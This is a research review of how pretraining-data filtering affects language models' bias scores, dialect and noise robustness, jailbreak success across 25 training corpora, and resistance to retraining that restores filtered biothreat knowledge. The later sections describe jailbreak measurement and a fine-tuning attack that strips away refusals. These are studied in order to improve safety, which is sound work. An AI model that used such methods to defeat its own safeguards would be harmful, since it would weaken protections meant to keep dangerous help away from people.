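Li and colleagues tested their finished DCLM model for bias and toxicity alongside three other base models of similar size. In the table, higher scores on BBQ and Winogender are better. CivilComments measures how accurately a model recognises toxic comments, and the last column shows the share of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | BBQ | Winogender | CivilComments | Toxic output |
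|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Li and colleagues conclude that their model is about as biased as the others but worse at recognising toxic comments. This is a fair description of these four models, although the two bias tests rank them in opposite orders, apart from a tie on Winogender. The BBQ column gives the share of correct answers rather than the bias score, so a model can do well simply by understanding the questions.

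The table is weak evidence about filtering because the models differ in many other ways. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, compared with about 2.5 trillion for DCLM's main seven-billion-parameter run. That run ended with a mix that was 30% mathematical and scientific text, and its final weights are an average of two versions. The developers of Llama and Mistral chose their own architectures and training settings. They also filtered their data, so none of the four models is an unfiltered baseline. DCLM's low CivilComments score could come from missing toxic text, as in the experiments that filtered C4 for toxicity, but Llama 2 scored almost the same, and both models are close to guessing if half the comments are toxic.

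Li and colleagues could have made a much better comparison by running the bias tests on the seven-billion-parameter models they had trained with the same code on C4, Dolma, RefinedWeb and other corpora. However, most of these models scored near chance on MMLU, so they might have performed poorly on BBQ as well.

### Validity problems

A model that guesses on BBQ gets a bias score near zero, as does a capable model with no stereotypes. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports base models with accuracies of 0.33 to 0.48 on questions whose text contains the answer, where guessing would give 0.33. Their stereotype scores were all close to neutral, and the researchers conclude that the test didn't reliably measure bias in these models.

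In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was by far the most accurate model on BBQ, at 89.5%, but it also gave the most stereotyped answers when the text didn't settle the question. Only two other models were more than 40% accurate, and most models had bias scores below zero. A training-data filter that makes a model better at reading questions could therefore raise its bias score without strengthening any stereotype.

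WinoBias has the same weakness. On WinoGrande, a general test of pronoun resolution where guessing between the two options would score 50%, the standard Pythia models score 53% at 70 million parameters and 61% at 6.9 billion. Models that score so little above chance may be answering WinoBias questions based on the nearest words.

Some items are also badly made. Biderman and colleagues used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, citing work that questioned the validity of the original. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mention the well-known mistake of treating a statement about Norwegian salmon as comparable to a stereotype about Norwegian people. Revising the items can remove errors like this, but word frequency will still affect the probability of a sentence.

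The link between stereotype scores and harm is the weakest part of this evidence. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) classifies BBQ as a comparative test, as opposed to one that examines the output for one group at a time. A request for a reference letter for one employee doesn't require the model to choose between two people, but the letter might still be worse for a woman than for a man, and a BBQ score wouldn't show by how much. Belem and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to particular applications. None of these retraining experiments tested the models on a task such as writing letters or screening job applications.

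### Comparing selection methods

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have pretrained models on the output of several current quality filters and compared the models' fairness. The BabyLM experiment is the closest recent work, but it used a very small corpus and removed toxic sentences. *Repetition over Diversity*, a 2026 study of German quality filters, trains models with up to a billion parameters but leaves the effect on bias to future work.

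Udagawa and colleagues at IBM filtered Common Crawl text but did not pretrain a model on the result because of the cost. They classified each sentence by whether it describes a group positively, neutrally or negatively, then dropped negative sentences until these made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. The probability of finding "terrorist" in a sentence about Arab people fell to 46% of its earlier value, while "generosity" became slightly more common.

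*The Role of Data Selection on the Fairness of Large Language Models*, a project at Purdue University's CERIAS, aims to fill this gap but has not reported results. The researchers plan to train BERT-style models on corpora with different demographic make-ups and measure fairness after pretraining and again after fine-tuning for a particular task. Since Sellam and colleagues could not distinguish a difference of 0.064 from chance with 25 seeds on each side, the project will need many training runs and more than 60 occupations to detect an effect of that size.

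## Dialects, noise and rare cases: performance after filtering or pruning

Stereotype tests are written in standard English, but many users write in a dialect, make typing errors or ask about unusual subjects. Researchers use "robustness" for two separate questions, how well a finished model handles such input and whether training still works when the corpus contains junk.

### Training on the unfiltered web

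Mohri and colleagues provide the best evidence that training works despite low-quality text in the data. They compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five versions filtered at very different levels of strictness.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Not too much repetition | 45.3% |
| Classified as English | 28.2% |
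| All the RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| Full DCLM recipe | 2.1% |

The advantage of training on the unfiltered sample with large amounts of compute depended on model size, which ranged from 15 million to one billion parameters. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered sample performed worse than those trained on the first four filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely ever to make up the difference. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered sample outperformed those trained on any of the five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached this point sooner.

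The DCLM version had only about 14 million tokens, which a large model can practically memorise. Mohri and colleagues therefore also tried 100 million tokens of DCLM text, and training on the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

The main measure is the average loss on three datasets: the English part of C4, the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu, and the synthetic texts of Cosmopedia. All three are clean, which should favour models trained on filtered text, yet the model trained on the unfiltered sample did better. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern. However, the three datasets contain little slang or dialect, and the experiment didn't test fairness or resistance to attack.

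Mohri and colleagues also estimate how much compute it would take for training on the whole 240-trillion-token DCLM pool to beat training on its RefinedWeb version. With a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered data pulled ahead after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a two-billion-token sample, and ten over a ten-billion-token sample. Training a model with $M$ parameters on $N$ tokens takes about $6MN$ arithmetic operations. Extending the trend to the full pool gives roughly $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times the $5 \times 10^{26}$ that they cite for the largest current training runs.

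Mohri and colleagues made this estimate in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes over the pool. Both give a total of $10^{30}$ operations, but the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and the second about 174 trillion. The full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample they tested. The estimate covers only the RefinedWeb rules, so it can't be used to predict when raw text would beat the stricter DCLM corpus. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the limiting factor.

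### Junk that differs from ordinary text

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the sample. One was random strings built from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. The other was more Common Crawl documents, with their words in random order. In the most extreme case, they added eight times as much shuffled text as there was ordinary text.

Random strings and shuffled text both hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, the gap between the mixtures with random strings and the plain sample had narrowed, and all but the most extreme mixture with shuffled text beat the plain sample after about 11 billion training tokens. Shuffled text still carries some information, since "France" and "Paris" occur together even when the words of "The capital of France is Paris" are out of order.

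Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found similar tolerance in much smaller models. They trained GPT-2-sized models (124 million parameters) on OpenWebText mixed with random tokens. When random tokens made up 20% of the corpus, loss on clean text rose by only about 1%.

A short calculation explains why the harm is so small. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the documents is noise. An ideal model of the mixed corpus would give a document $x$ the probability

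$$p_{mix}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{clean}(x) + \alpha\,p_{noise}(x) \geq (1-\alpha)\,p_{clean}(x)$$

For a clean document of $n$ tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most $-\ln(1-\alpha)/n$. With 20% noise and 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0002. Welbl and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound how much an output filter can raise loss. The first few words of a clean document show that it isn't gibberish, and after that, what the model has learned about gibberish no longer affects its predictions.

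One of Mohri and colleagues' results fits this explanation well. The model trained with shuffled text lost its advantage when they measured loss only on the first token of each document, which has no earlier context to show whether the text is shuffled. Real models do worse than the ideal one because they have limited capacity and spend part of their training on the noise.

Ru and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their warning that noise may still harm performance on downstream tasks. They trained linear classifiers on the models' activations for four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% for the model trained on clean text and between 71.1% and 71.3% for the models trained with 1%, 5% and 20% uniformly random tokens. It fell to 69.8% only for a model whose noise came from a narrow range of tokens. When they used a small neural network instead of a linear classifier,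 that model scored 71.1%, compared with 71.0% for the clean one. The result is more useful as a warning about loss as a measure, because the model with the narrow noise had a lower loss on clean text than the one with the same amount of uniform noise, despite its lower accuracy with the linear classifier.

The calculation also implies that bad text should be more dangerous when the context gives no sign that it is wrong, as when an otherwise ordinary page claims that the capital of France is Copenhagen. Mohri and colleagues argue that such text is rare. They had GPT-5-mini judge Common Crawl documents related to exam questions in four subjects, and in each subject at least 12 times as many documents supported the correct answer as contradicted it. The companies' imitations of African American Language that Deas and colleagues found in C4 are probably more like the false claim than like gibberish,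 since they resemble the real dialect. A large model's tolerance of random strings is therefore little reason to expect it to ignore the imitations.

Mohri and colleagues also derive a condition for when filtering helps. Suppose a share $P$ of the training text relevant to a question supports the right answer, and a filter keeps a share $a$ of the text supporting the right answer and a share $b$ of the text supporting wrong answers. The share supporting the right answer then changes by the same formula as a group's share of a corpus, so the filter helps only if $a$ is larger than $b$, and it can't help much if $P$ is already close to 1. A very strict filter may remove nearly all the relevant text, making $a$ close to zero, which is most likely for rare subjects and kinds of writing.

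### Text that the corpus leaves out

The harm from removing a kind of text completely has no limit like $-\ln(1-\alpha)/n$. The best data on this harm come from Paloma, a benchmark that Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*. It measures perplexity separately on 546 domains, such as individual Reddit forums, academic fields and programming languages.

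Separate scores are necessary because an average can hide a large loss for a small group. If domain $d$ makes up a share $w_d$ of the test tokens and has an average loss of $\ell_d$, ordinary perplexity is

$$PPL = \exp\Big(\sum_d w_d\,\ell_d\Big)$$

Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of the tokens. A filter lowers the loss on all other text from 3.00 to 2.98 and raises the loss on the dialect from 4 to 5. Overall perplexity improves from 20.3 to 20.1, even though perplexity on the dialect rises from 55 to 148.

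Magnusson and colleagues trained six models, each with a billion parameters and on about 150 billion tokens, changing only the corpus. C4, RefinedWeb and the English part of mC4 (a larger corpus related to C4) came only from Common Crawl. Dolma, the Pile and RedPajama also included sources such as books, scientific papers and code.

The models trained only on Common Crawl sometimes failed badly. The C4 model's perplexity reached 391,171 on RedPajama's scientific papers, which contain a lot of LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give about one eighth of that perplexity. The same model had a perplexity of 14 on the academic papers in Dolma, which other developers had processed differently, so the failure seems to have come from the formatting rather than the scientific content.

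Between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens of training, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains and the mC4 model on 43, while the other four models together had only six such declines. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the mC4 model may have got worse on one domain because content filters had removed words that are common in discussions of dating and sexuality. The RefinedWeb model did not deteriorate in this way. Its text also comes only from Common Crawl, but its developers blocked adult sites by address instead of by word. This fits the idea that C4-style filters caused the problem, but the corpora also differ in other ways, and there was only one training run for each.

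Paloma also includes tweets that a classifier labelled as African American or White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues used the same classifier on C4, but it was trained on tweets, so its labels are probably more reliable here than on web pages. Single training runs can mislead here too. The RedPajama model's perplexity on these tweets jumped at the final checkpoint, shortly after a small disturbance in training, and someone who looked only at the finished models might have blamed the corpus.

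A comparison of two Pythia models suggests that larger models may not improve equally on the dialects in African American and White-aligned tweets. The model with seven billion parameters had lower perplexity than the one with a billion on every domain, but the smaller model was better at predicting some words and word fragments. These made up 32.1% of vocabulary items on average in the tweets, compared with 8.5% in text from the most common websites in C4. Of the items that the smaller model predicted better, 77.6% showed this advantage in the African American tweets and 71.3% in the White-aligned tweets. The difference between the dialects is modest, and the comparison varies model size, not training text.

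Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, came closer to isolating the effect of filters. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters with different quality and toxicity filters and published training curves for many tests, including perplexity on Paloma's dialect tweets. But they chose Dolma's filters to maximise performance across the full set of tests, so gains elsewhere could outweigh a loss on a dialect. Filters chosen this way can leave very little dialect text. By Deas and colleagues' count, only 0.0009% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu, one of the most strictly filtered corpora, are in African American Language.

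### Misspelled training text and dialects

Some of the noise that filters remove might help models handle dialects. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, tested this by continuing to train the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on German, Italian and Arabic web text. In one version they left the text unchanged. In another they misspelled words in about half the documents by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters. Three other versions changed how words were split into tokens, replaced random tokens, or imitated regular sound differences between dialects.

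They then froze the model, trained simple classifiers on its activations using only examples in the standard language, and tested the classifiers on dialects. One task was to identify what a user wants, such as setting an alarm, from a request in Swiss German or Neapolitan. They ran each version three times with different seeds. The table averages the dialect scores over three tasks per language.

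| Language | Original model | Unchanged text | Misspelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39.5 | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| Italian | 46.7 | 49.6 | 50.3 |
| Arabic | 59.6 | 63.3 | 63.2 |

Srivastava and Chiang report improvements over the original model in 43 of 45 comparisons, with an average gain of 3.0 points. However, nine of those comparisons are for training on unchanged text, which produced an average gain of 2.8 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from more training in the language. The three versions with other changes did no better on average than the unchanged text.

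Training on misspelled text gave a clear additional benefit only in German, where the dialects in these tests differ from the standard language largely in spelling. On the Swiss German requests, for example, accuracy was 53.0% for the original model, 51.9% after training on unchanged text and 60.0% after training on misspelled text. In a smaller repeat with another model, Qwen2, misspelled text again gave the best dialect performance overall, although the original model was better at recognising names in German and Arabic.

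The experiment also shows that a perplexity test like Paloma can fail to detect an improvement in dialect performance. Training on unchanged text lowered the models' loss the most, but training on misspelled text gave the highest dialect scores in six of the nine combinations of language and task. After training on misspelled text, gains in dialect scores had almost no correlation with improvements in loss (0.01). They correlated strongly (0.81) with how similar the model's activations had become for the same sentence in the standard language and in a dialect.

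Srivastava and Chiang's results make it plausible that removing badly spelled pages from a pretraining corpus would make a model worse at some dialects. However, they did not vary any filter or test an English dialect, and natural misspellings may not have the same effect as random ones. Testing this would require training models on corpora with and without badly spelled pages.

### Pruning and the worst class

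Data pruning raises the same problem with averages, and the clearest experiments come from image classification. Pruning methods usually train a preliminary model, score each training example by how that model handles it, and keep only the highest-scoring examples. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples for which the model's probability of the correct label fluctuates most during this training.

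Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, tested what several such methods do to individual classes of images. If $r_k$ is the model's accuracy on images of class $k$, they report

$$\text{worst-class accuracy} = \min_k r_k \qquad\qquad \text{gap} = \max_k r_k - \min_k r_k$$

The pruning method Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy of all the methods on both CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and the larger ImageNet, but its worst-class accuracy was very poor on both. When it kept only 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely. It tended to remove the most images from the classes that were already hardest for the model. Other methods did less damage, and a few slightly improved on training with the full dataset.

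Vysogorets and colleagues propose a method, also called DRoP, that keeps more examples from difficult classes. It sets the share kept from class $k$ in proportion to the class's error rate, $1 - r_k$, up to 100%, and chooses examples at random within each class. When they removed half of CIFAR-100 this way, worst-class accuracy rose from 35.8% with the full dataset to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by almost six points. These figures are averages over three seeds, but CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the choice of images alone gives the 35.8% figure a standard error of about five points.

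The number of training examples in each class can affect how errors are divided between the classes. Suppose a classifier must separate two equally common classes by a single measurement, which has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first class, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the second. The threshold with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second. If the training set instead contains twice as many examples of the second class, the best threshold for that set misclassifies 9.1% of each class. Equalizing the error rates in this way raises the average error from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

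In the same example, pruning the most typical members of each class also removes more of the easier class, but the threshold barely moves because the removed examples are far from the boundary between the classes. Vysogorets and colleagues therefore recommend selecting examples at random within each class.

In *RCAP*, Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026) study this problem with images. They choose a new subset in every pass through the data and give a larger share to classes with high loss. They report better worst-group accuracy than earlier pruning methods at every level of pruning they tried.

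Researchers have also studied pruning pretraining text for language models, for example in *When Less is More* (2023), but this text has no class labels. The nearest equivalent would be comparing the loss on each domain or dialect before and after pruning, and reporting the largest increase alongside the average. Copying DRoP's method would be harder, because high loss on a kind of text doesn't necessarily mean the model needs more of it. Magnusson and colleagues found that short posts had high perplexity because they gave the model little context, and a corpus weighted by loss could fill up with short posts or gibberish.

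## Twenty-five training corpora and resistance to jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are deliberate attacks, unlike the typing errors and unfamiliar dialects that also test a model's robustness. *Jailbroken* (2023) defines a jailbreak as a modified version of a request that the model was trained to refuse, intended to get an on-topic response. Attack success varies by chance between training runs, as stereotype scores do, so researchers need to train several models on each corpus to tell whether the text affects attack success.

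### The DataDecide models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) released 1,050 base models trained on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from four million to one billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. They tested how well small models predict which corpus will give the highest accuracy at one billion parameters. When they compared two recipes using 150-million-parameter models, the recipe with the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks was also the better one at one billion parameters about 80% of the time.

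The recipes include C4, RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline. Some leave out part of Dolma, such as its code or Reddit posts, some mix Dolma with DCLM-Baseline, and others add a further quality filter. All the billion-parameter models have the same architecture and were trained on 100 billion tokens, so they differ only in their data and seed. One billion parameters is the only size at which all three runs per recipe continued to the end.

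Training the suite took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips. Since the models are public, other researchers can test them for side effects with a small fraction of that compute, and Magnusson and colleagues encourage work on biases in data selection. The suite can't answer every question about filtering, because none of the recipes is raw web text and no two differ only in a toxicity filter. An experiment that adds 4chan posts to a clean corpus is more informative about toxic text.

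### Which prompts break a model

DataDecide's base models have no safety training, so there are no refusals for a jailbreak to get past. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, therefore gave each of the 75 one-billion-parameter models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models. They used Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe in which a model first imitates example answers, including refusals, and then learns to prefer the better of two answers.

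The team collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public benchmarks. WildGuard, an automated judge, labelled each response as a refusal or not. From these labels, the team calculated each model's success rate for every prompt and how strongly these rates correlated between pairs of models.

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues correct for this with

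$$r_{corrected} = \frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the ordinary correlation between models $a$ and $b$, and $\rho$ is a model's reliability. If the rates from a model's odd-numbered and even-numbered responses have correlation $h$, the reliability of all 20 responses is estimated as $2h/(1+h)$. For models built on the same DCLM-Baseline base model, the ordinary correlation averaged 0.930 and the reliabilities were between 0.936 and 0.951, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.985.

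The table shows the average corrected correlation for each kind of pair. The last column covers 1,212 prompts that combine 91 jailbreak templates with 300 harmful requests. For these prompts, the team subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, because some templates work on almost any model and some requests are easy to refuse.

| What the two models share | Pairs | All prompts | Template and request effects removed |
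|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and base model | 75 | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| Recipe only | 300 | 0.811 | 0.421 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.365 |

A new pretraining run on the same corpus lowers the correlation by 0.173. Changing the corpus as well lowers it by only another 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.043). The order of the three averages is the same for all 25 recipes.

The recipe has a detectable effect on a model's pattern of jailbreak results. When the researchers matched models from one run per recipe to the average pattern of the other two runs, they identified the right recipe for 24 of 50 models, compared with two expected by chance. But much of what a red team learns from testing a single model is specific to that training run. The most successful template was the same in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just a recipe.

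Fixing the seed doesn't remove this variation. Chang and colleagues repeated one DCLM-Baseline run twice with the same initial weights and data order. Across these three runs, models correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for models with different seeds than to the 0.985 for models that share a base model. Identical OLMo 2 runs also gave different results in the pronoun-swapping experiments.

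The clearest outlier is the recipe with the strictest educational filter in the suite, which keeps only the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline according to the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Models from its different runs correlated at 0.794 with each other, which is normal, but at only 0.647 with models from other recipes. This difference of 0.146 is much larger than those for the other 24 recipes, which range from 0.002 to 0.043. Excluding this recipe and recalculating from the published averages reduces the overall difference from 0.032 to about 0.021. A looser version of the filter, which keeps the top 10%, had a milder effect. Its models correlated at 0.748 with those from other recipes, compared with 0.786 for DCLM-Baseline itself.

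### How often the attacks succeed

A correlation shows whether the same prompts tend to work best against two models, not whether the models fail equally often. Suppose three prompts succeed against one model 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and against another 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. The correlation is 1, but the second model fails three times as often on average. A corpus could therefore make models much safer or less safe without changing which prompts work best.

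The next table gives the average success rate for each recipe. The judge missed many refusals. In an audit of responses from across the recipes, it labeled 54.9% as non-refusals, while human annotators labeled 29.7% that way. Chang and colleagues therefore also report a corrected rate, which is the judge's figure multiplied by the estimated share of its non-refusal labels that were correct. "DCLM filter" means the team's reproduction of the DCLM quality classifier unless otherwise noted, and "educational filter" means the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

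| Recipe | Judge's rate (%) | Corrected rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 51.5 | 27.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.7 | 28.8 |
| FineWeb-Pro | 46.8 | 24.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 57.6 | 30.3 |
| RefinedWeb and Dolma's Common Crawl text | 54.9 | 28.9 |
| – DCLM filter, top 20% | 50.0 | 26.4 |
| – DCLM filter, top 10% | 46.4 | 24.6 |
| – original DCLM filter, top 10% | 49.6 | 26.1 |
| – DCLM filter retrained on Tülu 3 data, top 10% | 55.8 | 29.4 |
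| Dolma 1.7 | 54.5 | 28.7 |
| – without code | 53.6 | 28.2 |
| – without mathematics and code | 51.9 | 27.3 |
| – without Reddit | 53.8 | 28.4 |
| – without Flan (instruction data) | 50.8 | 26.7 |
| Dolma 1.6 with extra sources | 52.8 | 27.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 48.7 | 25.7 |
| – DCLM filter, top 20% | 50.9 | 26.9 |
| – DCLM filter, top 10% | 50.0 | 26.3 |
| – DCLM filter, top 7%, educational score of 2 or more | 53.5 | 28.2 |
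| – DCLM filter, top 7%, educational score of 3 or more | 55.8 | 29.3 |
| – educational filter, top 10% | 52.3 | 27.4 |
| – educational filter, top 3% | 66.4 | 34.7 |
| 25% DCLM-Baseline, 75% Dolma | 52.3 | 27.6 |
| 50% DCLM-Baseline, 50% Dolma | 52.1 | 27.5 |
| 75% DCLM-Baseline, 25% Dolma | 53.0 | 28.0 |

The results don't support a general claim that quality filtering makes models easier or harder to attack. A stricter DCLM filter on the mix of RefinedWeb and Common Crawl text was associated with a drop in successful attacks from 54.9% to 46.4%, while a stricter educational filter on DCLM-Baseline was associated with a rise from 48.7% to 66.4%. Each recipe's average has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain either change. But these are the most striking of many possible comparisons, and retraining the DCLM filter on Tülu 3 data removed the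 apparent benefit.

Judge errors could also explain part of the high rate under the strictest educational filter. The correction uses the same factors for every recipe, so it would not reveal whether the judge makes more mistakes on one recipe's models. The audit covered only about 16 responses per recipe, too few to check this. More human labels for that recipe would help. These rates also don't measure how often attacks produced dangerous help, because a non-refusal can be harmless or useless.

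### Recipe effects and run-to-run variation

Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in corrected success rates to the recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. So the corpus matters more for how often jailbreaks succeed than for which prompts succeed. But the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, and the result depends heavily on the strictest educational filter. Without that recipe, the published averages imply a share of roughly 28%, assuming the variation within recipes stays the same. With a second judge, Qwen3Guard, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%.

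For a developer comparing two corpora, the standard error of a recipe's average success rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}}$$

where $n_B$ is the number of pretraining runs and $n_P$ the number of post-training runs for each. The standard deviations are 2.7 points between pretraining runs ($\sigma_B$) and 2.1 points between post-training runs ($\sigma_P$). A single model therefore has a standard error of 3.4 points, about the same as the standard deviation of 3.5 points between recipes. Post-training one base model four times only reduces the error to 2.9 points, while three separate pretraining runs reduce it to 2.0. Getting down to one point would take about 12 pretraining runs.

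Comparisons using one model per recipe put two recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all six models. DataDecide's 150-million-parameter models misordered recipes by accuracy roughly 20% of the time. A single full-sized model therefore ranks corpora by jailbreak resistance no better than a much smaller one ranks them by accuracy.

Across the 25 recipes, average benchmark accuracy and attack success had a correlation of −0.41, so the more accurate models tended to be slightly harder to jailbreak. Choosing a corpus for accuracy therefore showed no sign of making models easier to jailbreak. With so few recipes, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to just below zero, and a single unusual recipe could change the correlation substantially.

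### Shared post-training and model size

Using the same post-training for every model isolates the effect of the corpus, but only under that post-training. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training for three recipes using different public safety data. The jailbreak success rate, as scored by the judge, fell from 49% to 25% for DCLM-Baseline, from 52% to 38% for the equal mix with Dolma, and from 52% to 36% for the mix with 25% DCLM-Baseline. The gap between recipes grew from less than four points to as much as 13. The judge may have overcounted less with the new safety data, so the real falls could be smaller. Changing the safety data also changed which prompts worked, and the correlation in prompt success between models from the same pretraining run was only 0.558.

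The effect of pretraining text can also depend on when researchers test the model. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of a partly trained billion-parameter model, each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. After identical fine-tuning, the web-text and safety-text copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Further training on preferred answers then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the web-text copy and 24.0 points for the safety-text copy. DCLM-Baseline text gave little or no protection against this drop.

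Lu and colleagues tested refusal of harmful requests rather than resistance to jailbreaks, and the protection almost disappeared when the added text was a tiny share of all the pretraining text. Their result still shows that two models can look equally safe at one stage of training and respond differently to the next stage. Chang and colleagues tested their models after preference training and left out the reinforcement learning that comes next in the OLMo 2 recipe, on which they based their work.

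Model size is a bigger limitation, since current assistants have far more than a billion parameters. With DCLM-Baseline as the corpus, the attack success rate scored by the judge fell from 78% at 150 million parameters to 70% at 300 million and 49% at a billion. The team did not compare corpora at the smaller sizes, so it is unclear whether the effect of the corpus grows or shrinks with scale. The fall in attack success may not continue in larger models, since *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* finds that, without explicit safety training, larger models are not consistently more robust.

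*SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, credits data curation, along with multi-stage alignment and red-teaming, for much of the recent improvement in models. It also reports fine-tuning two older models on the HarmBench test to see whether exposure to test questions could explain the newer models' advantage, and a large gap remained. This is evidence against that explanation, but it can't show how much pretraining data contributed. To measure that contribution, researchers would need to repeat the recipe comparison with larger models. Chang and colleagues cite about 15,000 hours on A100 chips for one seven-billion-parameter run, so 75 runs would take more than 1.1 million hours.

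## Removing hazardous topics: resistance to later retraining

A jailbreak changes only the prompt, but anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it. A short run on harmful examples usually undoes the refusals taught in post-training. *Deep Ignorance* reports that earlier safeguards consistently failed within several hundred steps of retraining. Refusal training seems to leave hazardous knowledge in the model, so some researchers have tried to keep that knowledge out of the pretraining data.

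Tamper resistance is the amount of retraining needed to restore a missing ability. If $h_t$ is the model's score on a test of that ability after $t$ steps of retraining, one measure is

$$T = \min\{t : h_t \geq h_{\text{unprotected}}\}$$

where $h_{\text{unprotected}}$ is the score of a comparable model with no safeguard. A better attack could always give a smaller $T$, so experiments can only show how long a model holds out against the attacks they try. The attacker also needs suitable training text, which may cost more than the computing time.

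### Filtering out hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 research papers, and a second pass reduced these to a list of 6,178. Any document with at least two listed terms went to a classifier, which estimated the probability that the text was about biological threats. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

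The word list alone flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a test set that included web pages, it caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would have reduced the share of pretraining documents removed to 0.94%. The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they used either the word list alone or the classifier with a threshold of about 0.01.

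The models each had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM. The last 50 billion tokens included more scientific papers and instructions. The models given filtered data were trained on some text twice to reach the same total.

The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer without seeing the question. A second version presents each of the four options separately and counts the one with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's answer.

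| Filter in main stage / last stage | Proxy test, options shown | Proxy test, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| List / list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| List / list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier / same | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier / list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

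All four filtered models score close to guessing when the answer options are hidden. When the options are shown, they keep about half of the unfiltered model's 18-point advantage over guessing, so they may still contain some relevant information or be good at eliminating wrong answers. Each set-up was run only once, but the four filtered models scored similarly, so chance is unlikely to explain the results.

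The general tests show little harm, but single runs are noisy. Nearly all of the apparent improvement from 56.1 to 57.9 comes from a seven-point rise on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. Removing virology is unlikely to improve word prediction that much, so the rise is probably noise.

### Retraining the filtered models

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on 24,453 papers about the filtered subjects for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. This was a strong attack in one respect, because the papers included those that experts had used to write the test questions.

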